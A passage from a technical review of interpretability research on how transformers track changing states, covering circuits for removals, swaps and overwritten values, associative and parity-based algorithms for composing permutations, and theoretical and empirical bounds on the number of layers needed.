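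This is an example of a probe finding information that a model doesn't use. The signal at the box number is more complete than the tag at the object token, since it includes the box, but it has no detectable effect on the answer. It also fades as the text gets longer, while the tag stays readable throughout.

Word order is probably one reason the tag doesn't vary with the box. In "Remove the hat from Box 0", "hat" comes before "Box 0", so a tag at "hat" can't depend on which box the instruction names. Every phrase in these texts puts the object before the box, so the experiments don't show whether a model would use the box if the instruction began with it.

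### Three predicted failures

In the original test, a tag that doesn't specify a box is enough, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object, so an object that leaves its box is gone from the world. Tang and colleagues realized that the tag should cause errors in other situations, and wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

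| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains... | 84% | 49% |
| The same object in two boxes | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains... | 56% | 27% |
| An object put back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains... | 62% | 1% |

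Predicting errors that nobody had tested for is strong support for a mechanism, and the second situation is the most convincing of the three. The first is less clear because the instruction is impossible to carry out. A person who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might well conclude that the writer named the wrong box and wants the hat gone. In the third, the larger model hardly ever makes the predicted error, so it must have some way to let a later Put override an earlier Remove, which a tag that only suppresses the object can't do.

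Tang and colleagues then tried to repair the errors by erasing the tag. In CodeLlama-13B, this restored the object in 66% of the errors with the wrong box and 73% of those with two identical objects, but only 24% of those where the text put an object back. They suggest that in the last case the model must also get the order of the two updates right, which erasing a tag can't fix.

### Move, and the missing removal circuit

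The erasure experiments suggest that CodeLlama-13B treats a Move as a Remove and a Put, with a removal tag on the object and a "present" signal at the number of the new box. Erasing the "present" signal made the model leave out the object, as it did for Put, and erasing the removal tag made the model place the object back in its old box. Erasing the removal signal at the box number had no effect, as with Remove. Tang and colleagues did not trace a separate circuit of heads for Move.

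The model suppresses a removed object more strongly when the Remove sentence names the box in question, so it must also have some information about the box, even if that information is too weak to prevent the errors in the table. Tang and colleagues guessed that, at the last token, the model might find the removed object by its position, as it does for objects in a description or a Put. They patched in parts of the Remove sentence from a text where the object at a different position was removed, and checked whether the model now left out the object at that position. They tried the object, the box number, the period and the whole sentence. Patching the whole sentence worked best, but it changed the answer as predicted in only about 15% of 200 texts, so position plays some role but isn't the main signal.

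For Remove, researchers know where the tag is and what happens when they erase it, but not which heads or MLPs write it or which ones use it to lower the object's logit. This differs from having a long list of components, because none have been identified and there may be only a few. A search for components that raise the correct answer's logit is poorly suited to finding a mechanism that works by lowering another answer's logit.

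### A compact circuit for one swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied another update and did find a small set of heads. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what Box R contains.

A model could handle the swap in two ways. It could work out the new contents of every box right after the swap and look up the answer later. Or it could keep the original links and, when the question asks about Box R, follow the swap to Box S and retrieve the sock from there. Oh and Demberg call the second option retrieval conditioned rebinding. To find out which one the model uses, they patched the residual stream at different tokens. Information about the sock went almost directly from its first mention to the end of the text, bypassing the swap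 sentence, while information about the boxes went through it. Patching the period after the swap had a limited effect, mostly on the box in question. Patching the last token before the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box they asked about. This agrees with Tang and colleagues, since the model again combines the information only after it has read the question.

Oh and Demberg then used path patching and pruning to find the heads involved in four models. They counted an answer as correct if the right object scored higher than the other objects in the text, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

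| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Circuit accuracy | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 5.7% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 10.8% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 6.3% | 71% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 3.9% | 84% | 99% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 34 to 38%. The circuits therefore account for most of the model's performance on a real state update, and they use a similar share of heads to the Llama-7B circuit for texts without updates. One group of heads acts as a pointer. When Oh and Demberg replaced the attention pattern of these heads in Gemma 2 9B with the pattern from a text that required a different box, the logit of the object in that box rose by 6.79. In a control test, the logit of an object that appeared only in the other text rose by just 0.26, so the heads select a location in the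 text and don't carry the object's name.

The accuracy measure ignores every word that isn't one of the candidate objects, and it doesn't show how much weaker the answers become. In Gemma 2 9B, the average lead of the right object over the other candidates fell from 8.87 to 2.76 when only the circuit was left. The final list of heads for that model also includes none from the group that should link boxes to objects in the description. Oh and Demberg suggest that these links may already be present at the relevant tokens. If so, the 38 heads are enough to use the links but don't include the parts that created them.

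Oh and Demberg also warn that their circuits may leave out backup components, and that the texts used to find the heads contain only one swap. One swap requires one redirection, from R to S. Put and Remove would require something else, which they leave to future work. Unlike Remove, a swap requires little more than giving the existing retrieval mechanism a new address, because the sock's name is in the text and the model only has to find it.

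### When old values stay in the text

Overwriting a value is another common update. For example, a user may tell a chatbot that their meals should be gluten-free and later ask for Mediterranean food instead. Both preferences stay in the conversation, and the model has to use the later one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in conversations and in simple lists that repeatedly assign new values to a variable. Of 333 errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on such lists, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. The model nearly always answered correctly when the list was just as long but the variable never changed.

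A linear probe could still identify the current value when the model wrongly answered with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained the probe on the last layer, at the position where the model answers, to pick the current value out of 21 possible values. On these errors, it gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in a Llama model. With shuffled labels, the average was between 3.2% and 6.4%.

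Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that a probe can find the right answer every time the model errs, even if no information was lost on the way to the output. Suppose a model always gives the first of two possible answers a score of 0, and gives the second −1 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. The model always picks the first answer, but the second answer's score always reveals which one is correct. In a late version of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes on the last vector had no detectable advantage over probes on the output scores.

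Interventions give a better idea of where the selection goes wrong. Guo and colleagues measured how a head divides its attention between old values and the current one:

ρ<sub>old</sub> = A<sub>old</sub> / (A<sub>old</sub> + A<sub>current</sub>)

Here A<sub>old</sub> is the attention to all earlier assignments and A<sub>current</sub> the attention to the latest. Averaged over heads and adjusted for length, the share going to earlier assignments was 19.4 percentage points higher when Qwen got the answer wrong. For 120 wrong answers, the researchers built a matching text that the model got right, by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying late layers closed 78.1% of the gap between the two runs, while copying early and middle layers had no effect. Copying the keys of the old values, which determine how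 much attention those values attract, closed 49.2%. Copying the key of the current value widened the gap.

The trouble comes largely from the old mentions, and there can be many of them. To identify the individual heads involved, Guo and colleagues used Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test every head. Removing the heads that favored old values corrected 38.4% of the errors, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. The heads that favored old values therefore contribute to the errors, but most errors remained after they were removed.

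Another test in Pythia-160M shows that a fix at one token may stop working when more text follows. Guo and colleagues replaced the key at the update with the one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question came right after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came in between, including another mention of the old value. The model's answer depends on how the update compares with everything else in the text when the question arrives, so a patch at the update alone can seem much more or less effective depending on what follows it.

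Much larger models also lose track of long series of updates. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs with 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between the slots of a warehouse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus 4.8's responses reached the length limit before finishing. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the text listed the final state, so reading a state and working it out from its history remain very different tasks for them. Because these models reason in writing before they answer, we can't tell from their errors whether they store the state in pieces internally.

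### Does the box task invite retrieval?

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't update step by step because the task doesn't require it. Every update names the object it affects, so a model can often answer correctly by finding the right mentions and ignoring those with a removal tag. Li and colleagues trained models on permutations, where this shortcut isn't available, and those models do combine updates across layers.

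Other tests allow similar shortcuts. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models about the relative positions of two individuals after a series of swaps. Some pairs stand in the same relation before and after the swaps, so a model can answer from the initial state alone. The paper compared performance on randomly chosen questions with performance on questions whose answers depend on the swaps. The gap was widest for models that did well with few swaps and badly with many, as we would expect if the models fall back on the initial state when they lose track.

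The box task may also make models look worse than they are. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that following the task's repetitive instructions is more like solving a puzzle than reading. They wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, then asked people and models where an object ends up. People chose the right place 79.3% of the time. Pythia models reached that level at 410 million parameters, and the largest, with 12 billion, was right 89.6% of the time. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words didn't change the results much, so the models weren't relying on where such objects are usually found.

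Because small models can do this, it is easier to study how they do it. But Drożdż and Heilbron looked only at the models' answers, which don't settle whether the models update a state. They also asked where one object was, which the last sentence about that object often reveals, whereas to say what is in a box, a model must check every object that might be in it.

Updates in code can avoid this shortcut, because a program can shuffle the values of its variables without naming the values again. The closest studies of such updates trained their own models. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers learned to follow shuffled variables in Python sessions only when the sessions printed the intermediate values often. This suggests that the final answer alone is too weak a training signal for them. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*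 (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes it from a third, and so on. The model learned to trace these chains back to the original number at every length tested, and to ignore irrelevant assignments.

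## How do transformers trained on long sequences of updates compute the final state?

A model can't solve the permutation task by retrieval, so it has to combine the updates. Li and colleagues trained transformers to do this for sequences of 100 updates. Their results suggest that the models merge neighboring updates into larger and larger blocks from layer to layer. Although the rule is simple, carrying it out takes many token positions and several layers.

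The task had two versions, one with three items (six possible orders) and one with five (120 possible orders). Li and colleagues generated a million sequences for each version and used 90% of them for training. Most of their models started as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. They also trained other Pythia and GPT-2 models, some from scratch. Each sequence had 100 updates of one token each, and the model had to give the current order of the items after every update.

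### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues first worked out four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- The sequential algorithm applies the updates one at a time, from left to right. Each layer completes one more update, so a sequence of 100 takes 99 layers.
- The parallel algorithm finds the final order in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. With three items, a model can do this by counting swaps and rotations. For five items, no such method is known.
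- The associative algorithm merges neighboring updates into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 updates.
- The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the final order, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then works out the rest in the same way as the associative algorithm.

The parity of an order is odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of two-item swaps to produce. The update 213 takes one swap, so it is odd, while 231 takes two and is even. The final order is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd updates. Rearranging the updates doesn't change this count, so a model can find the parity in a few layers. With five items, knowing the parity narrows the 120 possible orders to 60.

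The associative algorithm relies on the fact that grouping doesn't affect the result. Applying updates a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>4</sub> one by one has the same effect as merging the first two, merging the last two, and then merging the results. If h<sub>t,l</sub> is what the model holds at position t after layer l, the rule is

h<sub>t,l</sub> = h<sub>t−2<sup>l−1</sup>, l−1</sub> · h<sub>t, l−1</sub> = a<sub>t−2<sup>l</sup>+1</sub> ··· a<sub>t</sub>

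The product of several updates is the single update that has the same effect as applying them in order from left to right. Position t therefore holds the product of the last 2<sup>l</sup> updates, or of all updates so far if there are fewer.

Other kinds of network can also solve this task, but they differ in how many steps and how much width they need. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compared them mathematically in *Sequential Group Composition*. A recurrent network, which reads one update at a time and carries its result forward, needs as many steps as there are updates. The two-layer networks they analyzed combine all the updates at once and need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Deeper networks can avoid both the long series of steps and the exponential width by merging neighboring pairs.

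### Eight updates, layer by layer

Suppose three items start in the order ABC and the model reads the updates 213, 132, 321, 231, 231, 132, 213 and 312. Each update's digits give the items' new positions, so 213 swaps the first two. Applying the updates one at a time gives BAC, BCA, ACB, BAC, CBA, CAB, ACB and finally CBA.

The table shows how the associative algorithm gets the same result. It includes only the values that the final answer depends on.

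| | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Pos. 6 | Pos. 7 | Pos. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 213 | 132 | 321 | 231 | 231 | 132 | 213 | 312 |
| After layer 1 | | 312 | | 132 | | 321 | | 132 |
| After layer 2 | | | | 213 | | | | 231 |
| After layer 3 | | | | | | | | 321 |

In layer 1, each position merges its own update with the one before it. Position 2 then holds 312, which has the same effect as 213 followed by 132. In layer 2, each position merges its result with the one from two places back, so position 8 combines updates 5 and 6 with updates 7 and 8. In layer 3, position 8 merges the result from four places back, 213 at position 4, with its own 231 to get 321, which turns ABC into CBA.

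The final answer depends on all eight positions in the input, four after layer 1, two after layer 2 and one after layer 3. Most of these positions don't hold a world state. After layer 2, for example, position 8 holds the combined effect of updates 5 to 8, but the order of the items also depends on the first four updates. A probe for the current order would therefore fail at position 8 until after layer 3, even though six of the seven merges are complete by the end of layer 2.

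A model using the parity-associative algorithm would also count the odd updates. There are five here, so the final order must be BAC, ACB or CBA. The model would then need to merge only the information that distinguishes these three.

### Prefix patching

To find out which algorithm a model uses, Li and colleagues changed only the first update in a sequence, so that it ended in a different order. They ran the model on the altered sequence, but after one chosen layer they replaced the residual stream at positions 1 through t with its values from the original sequence. They then checked whether the model returned to its original answer. This method, called prefix patching, shows how far information about the first update has traveled by each layer.

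In the example above, restoring position 1 is enough at the input, because nothing else differs yet. After layer 1, the final answer gets its information about the first update from position 2, so the restored prefix must include positions 1 and 2. The prefix must reach position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3. Restoring only positions 1 to 3 after layer 2 has no effect, because the final answer doesn't use those values.

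Each algorithm also makes a prediction about linear probes that try to read the current order at every position.

| Algorithm | Prefix that must be restored | What probes can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one position longer after each layer | one more state after each layer |
| Parallel | only the first position up to a certain layer, then all positions | no states up to a certain layer, then all of them |
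| Associative | twice as long after each layer | twice as many states after each layer |
| Parity-associative | twice as long after each layer if the two final orders have the same parity, otherwise all positions once the model has found the parity | twice as many states after each layer, and parity everywhere after a few layers |

If a transformer uses the associative algorithm on a sequence of 100 updates, probes should recover about 8 states after layer 3, 64 after layer 6 and all 100 after layer 7.

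### What the trained models do

With both three and five items, the models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. In both groups, the length of the prefix that had to be restored grew roughly exponentially with depth, as did the accuracy of the probes for the current order. Every model that matched the associative algorithm in the patching test also matched it in the probing test.

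The groups differed in how they handled parity. In the parity-associative models, probes could read the parity in early layers, well before they could read the exact order. Restoring part of the prefix in the middle layers gave the model some information about the right order but left the parity wrong. In the associative models, probes could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. These models seem to get the parity right only because they get the order right.

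Probing and patching give somewhat different estimates of where the parity-associative models compute parity. In three-item models, parity could be decoded with probes at about layer 2, while patching results suggested layers 3 to 5. This gap can arise because a probe detects information as soon as it is present at the last position, whereas patching measures when the answer starts to depend on it.

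Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm. This is not very surprising, because at one update per layer, a 12-layer model could handle only about a dozen updates. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative. With three items, a transformer could find the exact order in a fixed number of layers, but the models used this kind of shortcut only for parity.

Li and colleagues also zeroed the residual stream at one position at a time. In early layers, zeroing almost any position badly damaged the final answer. In later layers, the positions that mattered were farther and farther apart, as in the table for eight updates. By the last layers, zeroing any single earlier position made little difference, because the final position already contained the information needed for the answer.

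The attention patterns support the same account. The parity-associative models have parity heads, which attend mostly to odd updates. Li and colleagues identified them by measuring the share of sequence lengths at which a head attended significantly more to odd updates than to even ones. The top two heads scored 90% and 86% in a three-item model and 84% and 81% in a five-item model. No head in the associative models scored above 6%. Some parity heads cover only part of the sequence. One responds to odd updates near the middle and another to those near the end, so even this simple count is spread across several heads.

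In the associative models, attention forms a tree in which later layers connect positions that are farther apart. But this tree became visible only after Li and colleagues removed all links with an attention weight of 0.95 or less, along with some others. Even then, it contained redundant and crossing links. They suspect it is several overlapping trees, some of which produce the answers at earlier positions.

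All of this evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues say that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient for a model to use the matching algorithm, and that the real mechanism is probably more complicated. They also leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found that in the box task, pretrained models combine the relevant information only once the question is clear.

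### Different runs, different algorithms

Which algorithm a model learned often depended on chance. Two training runs could produce different algorithms even if they differed only in the order of the training data. In experiments with three items, the type of model and its earlier training strongly influenced which algorithm it learned, while its size had little influence. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training the model on an extra task before the permutation task.

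| Model and earlier training | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without training on text | about half of the runs each |
| Pythia, trained on text | mostly associative |
| Pythia, from scratch | mostly parity-associative |
| Either, from scratch, after sequences in which certain updates tend to occur together | always associative |
| Either, from scratch, after training on parity alone | parity-associative |
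| Pythia, trained on text and then on parity alone | parity-associative |

In the fourth row, the model only had to predict the next update in sequences generated from four "topics", each with its own common updates. It isn't obvious why this should favor the associative algorithm, because the model doesn't have to combine any updates to predict the next one. When Li and colleagues used completely random sequences instead, the mix of algorithms stayed the same, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the effect.

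Li and colleagues also tried, without success, to control which algorithm GPT-2 learns. They expected parity to be less useful for short sequences, so they trained the model on 10 updates first, then 25, 50 and 100. Two of the five runs still learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one. After training on 25 updates, all five models were perfect at that length, but only the associative models could also handle 50 updates without further training.

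The two algorithms also develop differently during training. An associative model learns parity and the exact order together, first on short sequences and then on longer ones. A parity-associative model first learns parity for all 100 positions and only then the exact order.

Both kinds of model are nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy falls steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which it dropped below 98%. In the associative models, this length was the same for parity and for the exact order. In the parity-associative models, it was longer for parity, so at some lengths these models still get parity right, which rules out half of the orders, but often choose the wrong order from the other half. The associative models also generally gave the exact order correctly for longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. Li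 and colleagues suspect that the parity-associative models use a brittle method, perhaps partly memorization, to combine the information other than parity.

Even models that use the same algorithm can store its results differently. In the parity-associative models for three items, the vectors for the six orders form a triangular prism, with the odd orders at one end and the even orders at the other. Each long edge connects an odd order to an even one, and these pairings varied between models. A circuit or probe from one training run may therefore not work on a model from another, even if both models give the same answers.

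### When training stops at parity

Some transformers never learn to track more than parity over long sequences. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 updates. All five of their four-layer models for five items tracked only parity after the first few updates. At positions 17 to 100, such a model gives the exact order about once in 60 tries, as expected from guessing among the 60 orders with the right parity.

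Four layers of merging can cover only 16 updates, so these models could not have completed the associative algorithm. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because none of Zhang and Li's three 12-layer models learned to track the exact order either, even though 12 layers could cover 4,096 updates. One of the three did begin to do slightly better than guessing. Pythia-160M also has 12 layers, but it is much larger and had already been trained on text. We don't know which of these differences matters most.

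More training did not fix the problem. Zhang and Li trained one model with four items for five million steps, and it reliably got the exact order only for the first nine updates. Beyond that, it nearly always got the parity right, but when it did, it picked the right order only 8.3% of the time, close to the 1 in 12 expected from guessing.

Zhang and Li treat parity as one example of a broader shortcut, in which a model identifies a class of possible states without knowing which member of the class is correct. They tested this on four items with only even updates, where parity carries no information. The 12 possible orders of the items then fall into three classes of four, and a model can identify the class without knowing the order of the updates. The transformer picked the right class 99.96% of the time and the right order of the items 24.98% of the time, almost exactly the 25% expected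 from guessing within the class. In many of their models, shuffling the earlier updates barely changed the predictions at later positions, where the models had in effect learned to count updates instead of composing them.

Whether a model learns even the parity can depend on the run. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. With five items, they learned only the parity in 6 of 8 runs with 32 updates, 5 of 8 with 64, all 8 with 128 and none of 3 with 256. According to the paper, the models learned the parity only when they had to give the running answer at every position.

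*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues trained their models this way too. Their results therefore show what a transformer can learn when training supplies the correct state after every update. Ordinary text rarely does that. A story doesn't list every object's location after each sentence, so a language model may never get the feedback it needs to learn either algorithm.

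### Why the algorithm has no single location

In the example with eight updates, computing the final answer takes seven mergers, each at a different node, spread over three layers. Patching after layer 1 would point to positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, and patching after layer 2 would point to positions 4 and 8. Each result would be correct but would show only part of the computation. A researcher who tested only the last layer would find just the final position and might conclude that the whole computation happens there.

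The nodes also change with the length of the sequence. With seven updates instead of eight, the answer depends on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 after layer 1 and on positions 3 and 7 after layer 2. None of these nodes belongs to the circuit for eight updates. If a researcher averaged each node's importance over sequences of different lengths, every position would seem to matter somewhat and the tree would no longer be visible.

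The model needs all of these nodes because it has to answer at every position. Computing only the last of eight answers takes seven mergers, but computing all eight takes 17, even though many of them share intermediate results. A transformer that had to answer only at the end could skip ten of those mergers, though it might not learn the task with so little feedback. Some of the spread that Li and colleagues observed may therefore come from training the models to answer at every position.

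The number of components could still be small. A head applies the same weights at every position, so one head that looks back four places could serve every merger in its layer. But Li and colleagues patched the whole residual stream rather than single components, and although they identified heads that pick out odd updates, they did not identify the components that merge two blocks. MLPs probably do part of the merging. Marchetti and colleagues prove that no linear map can compute the product of a series of updates, and a head's copying is linear once its attention weights are fixed. If MLPs are involved, a circuit that lists only attention heads would show how the blocks move but omit the step that combines them.

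Recurrent networks, by contrast, can hold the state in one place. Zhang and Li trained six of them on even reorderings of five items and studied a stage of training at which the networks had narrowed the 60 possible orders down to three. In four of the networks, this information was in three directions of one layer's vector, and in the other two it was in seven. When Zhang and Li replaced only the values along these directions at update 50 with those from another sequence, at least 90% of the predictions over the next 50 updates matched the other sequence's state, as changed by the new updates. A recurrent network has to pass all its information about the past through one set of vectors at each step. A transformer can attend to any earlier position, so it doesn't have to combine this information into a single state until it gives an answer.

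## Does the smallest circuit grow with the number of updates?

The answer depends on what we count. A transformer that uses the associative algorithm needs one more layer each time the number of updates doubles, but its node count grows in proportion to the number of updates. The number of distinct components can grow as slowly as the number of layers. If the model writes down the state after every update, it may not need to grow at all.

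### Layers, components and nodes

Because the associative algorithm doubles the number of updates combined in each block with every layer, it needs log<sub>2</sub> T layers for T updates, rounded up. Each merger turns two blocks into one, so combining T updates into a single block takes T − 1 mergers, regardless of order. The earlier example with 8 updates took 7 mergers in 3 layers. For 64 updates, the algorithm needs 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 mergers in 6 layers.

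To turn these numbers into circuit sizes, suppose that in each layer one head fetches the earlier block and one MLP combines it with the later one. Each layer then adds two components to the circuit, and each merger adds two nodes. This assumption is an idealized minimum, since Li and colleagues did not identify the components that merge the blocks in their models.

| Algorithm | Updates | Layers | Components | Nodes for the final answer | Nodes for all answers |
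|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | 8 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 34 |
| Associative | 64 | 6 | 12 | 126 | 642 |
| Sequential | 8 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Sequential | 64 | 63 | 126 | 126 | 126 |

With eight times as many updates, the associative algorithm needs twice as many components and nine times as many nodes to compute the final answer. The sequential algorithm needs a new layer for every merger, so its number of components grows as fast as its number of nodes. It never uses fewer components than the associative algorithm, and it uses fewer nodes only if the model must answer after every update, because computing the last answer also produces all the earlier ones.

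*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves by construction that, for any system with a finite number of states, a transformer with depth proportional to log T can give the right state after each of T updates. The number of heads it needs per layer depends on the number of states but not on T, so the total number of heads grows only in proportion to log T.

A transformer can perform a deeper computation without additional components if it reuses its layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that, for an input of length n, runs the same eight layers log₂ n times and then runs nine final layers. It runs through 33 layers for an input of length 8 and 57 for one of length 64, but has only 17 distinct layers. Most language models don't reuse layers this way, so they need additional components for a deeper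 computation.

A model could also use fewer layers if each merger combined more than two blocks. Merging four at a time, it could handle 64 updates with 3 layers and 21 mergers, but each merger would be much harder. Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, so an MLP that looks up the result of each merger needs a table with 14,400 entries to merge pairs and about 207 million to merge groups of four. The circuit with the fewest components may therefore need the largest ones, which a count of heads and MLPs wouldn't show.

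### When a fixed number of layers is enough

Parity is the clearest example of a task that doesn't need more layers for longer sequences. Liu and colleagues show that a single layer can compute it. A head at the last position attends equally to all the updates to get the share that are odd, and the MLP converts this share into "odd" or "even". The circuit for the final answer has two components and two nodes, whether there are 8 updates or 64.

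Parts of this small circuit still grow with T. The head has to read from every position, so the number of connections between positions is proportional to T. The MLP has to recognize every possible count of odd updates, which takes a number of neurons proportional to T in Liu and colleagues' construction. The circuit also needs more numerical precision, because one more odd update changes the share by 12.5 percentage points with 8 updates but by only 1.6 with 64.

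A trained model may not learn all the counts it needs. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained on parity did worse on sequences with an unusual number of odd updates. They suggest that the models count the odd updates and then look up whether the count is odd or even, which fails for counts that were rare in training.

Many other tasks can be done with a fixed depth. Liu and colleagues rely on a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that any system with finitely many states can be broken into simple parts. If the only parts are memory cells and counters that return to zero after reaching a maximum, a transformer can handle each part with a fixed number of layers and stack those layers. The total depth then depends on the number of states but not on the number of updates. Reorderings of three or four items break down into these parts, but reorderings of five do not.

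*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the same theorem to sort state-tracking tasks into four levels, each with an example from programming:

| Level | What an update can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | set a value once | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Soluble | change a value based on itself | x = x + 5 |
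| General finite | change a value based on another one | swap x and y |

The paper proves that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the first three levels. The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers can have more digits as the input gets longer. If the number of digits is fixed, a standard transformer can solve only the first level in the paper's main mathematical model. Under other assumptions about rounding, it can also solve at most some second-level tasks.

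The box task with Put, Remove and Move seems to belong to the second level, because each update determines where an object is, regardless of what happened before. Finding the last update for each object takes no more layers for 12 updates than for one, though the number of nodes can grow with every phrase. Repeated swaps of unnamed contents belong to the third level with three boxes, as in Oh and Demberg's texts, and to the fourth with five or more.

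### TC<sup>0</sup>, NC<sup>1</sup> and the fourth level

The conjecture concerns two classes of problems, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>. Computer scientists define both using circuits of logic gates, which are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers look for in a trained model.

TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input. Each gate can read any number of inputs and can count, such as checking whether more than half of them are 1. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length, so a circuit can't have a separate gate for every possible sequence. NC<sup>1</sup> contains the problems that simpler gates, each with at most two inputs, can solve when the number of layers can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC<sup>0</sup> is also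 in NC<sup>1</sup>. Most researchers believe that NC<sup>1</sup> contains problems that are not in TC<sup>0</sup>, but nobody has proved it.

The argument that five items need growing depth has three steps:

1. Gates can imitate a transformer with a fixed number of layers within the limits of TC<sup>0</sup>, provided that its width grows at most polynomially and the number of digits at most logarithmically.
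2. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be rewritten as a series of reorderings of five items.
3. A transformer of fixed depth that tracked five items through any number of updates could therefore solve every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, and the two classes would be equal.

So unless TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are equal, the depth must grow with the number of updates. Liu and colleagues show that this already holds for the 60 even reorderings of five items, the smallest case of its kind. The argument from TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> rules out only a fixed depth, so it doesn't establish how fast the depth must grow. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a depth of log n as proven to be both necessary and sufficient for such problems, but a model that merges more blocks at once as the input grows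 could need somewhat fewer than log n layers.

The bound only weakly constrains the size of the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. It applies to a model that is correct at every length, so it doesn't set a requirement for any particular length. If a standard transformer needs another layer each time the length doubles, it needs at least one more component, which is a very small increase. The bound also doesn't predict how many heads a patching experiment will find. A circuit with 72 heads could be spread over 5 layers or 30, and the bound doesn't determine which.

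Merrill and Sabharwal also calculate how long an input a transformer with a given number of layers can handle. They construct transformers with 4 log<sub>2</sub> n + 5 layers for n updates (with the logarithm rounded up), which gives 17 layers for 8 updates and 29 for 64. The idealized count gives only 3 and 6 layers, but a real transformer also has to work out which positions should merge at each stage. By this formula, a 32-layer model such as Llama-7B is deep enough for 64 updates. Merrill and Sabharwal give the limit as 107, apparently because they leave out the rounding.

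### How many layers trained models need

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the 60 even reorderings of five items. They used 100 million sequences with up to 1,024 updates, and recorded the last position at which each model was right at least 95% of the time. For the best model at each depth, the results roughly followed this formula:

layers = 4.8 log<sub>2</sub> n − 15.8

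Each doubling of the number of updates therefore required about five more layers, close to the four in their construction. The formula gives 13 layers for 64 updates, but it fails for very short sequences, giving a negative number of layers for 8 updates.

Adding width helped much less. With six layers, the formula was n = 7.2 log<sub>2</sub> w − 41.7, where w is the length of the model's vectors. Doubling w from 512 to 1,024 raised the limit from about 23 updates to about 30. If the same trend continued, a six-layer model would need a w of about 26,000 to reach 64 updates, while adding seven layers would also be enough to reach 64.

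This is the most direct evidence that longer sequences require more layers in practice, but it measures the size of the whole model, not of a circuit inside it. Training also matters. The formula gives 16 layers for 100 updates, yet the 12-layer Pythia models that Li and colleagues trained were nearly perfect at this length. Liu and colleagues reached over 99% accuracy on 100 updates with at most 16 layers, but this was the best of 20 training runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

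Very shallow models fail much sooner. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, trained two-layer transformers on five items with 1 to 16 updates. Even with eight times the usual amount of training, the models solved the task only up to 6 updates, and from 12 updates on they did no better than guessing. Two layers that merge neighboring pairs can combine only four pieces of information, but the starting order and six updates make seven, so the models must have done something else. Merging three updates at a time would have required a table with only 1,728 entries for the updates, because the task used only 12 different ones.

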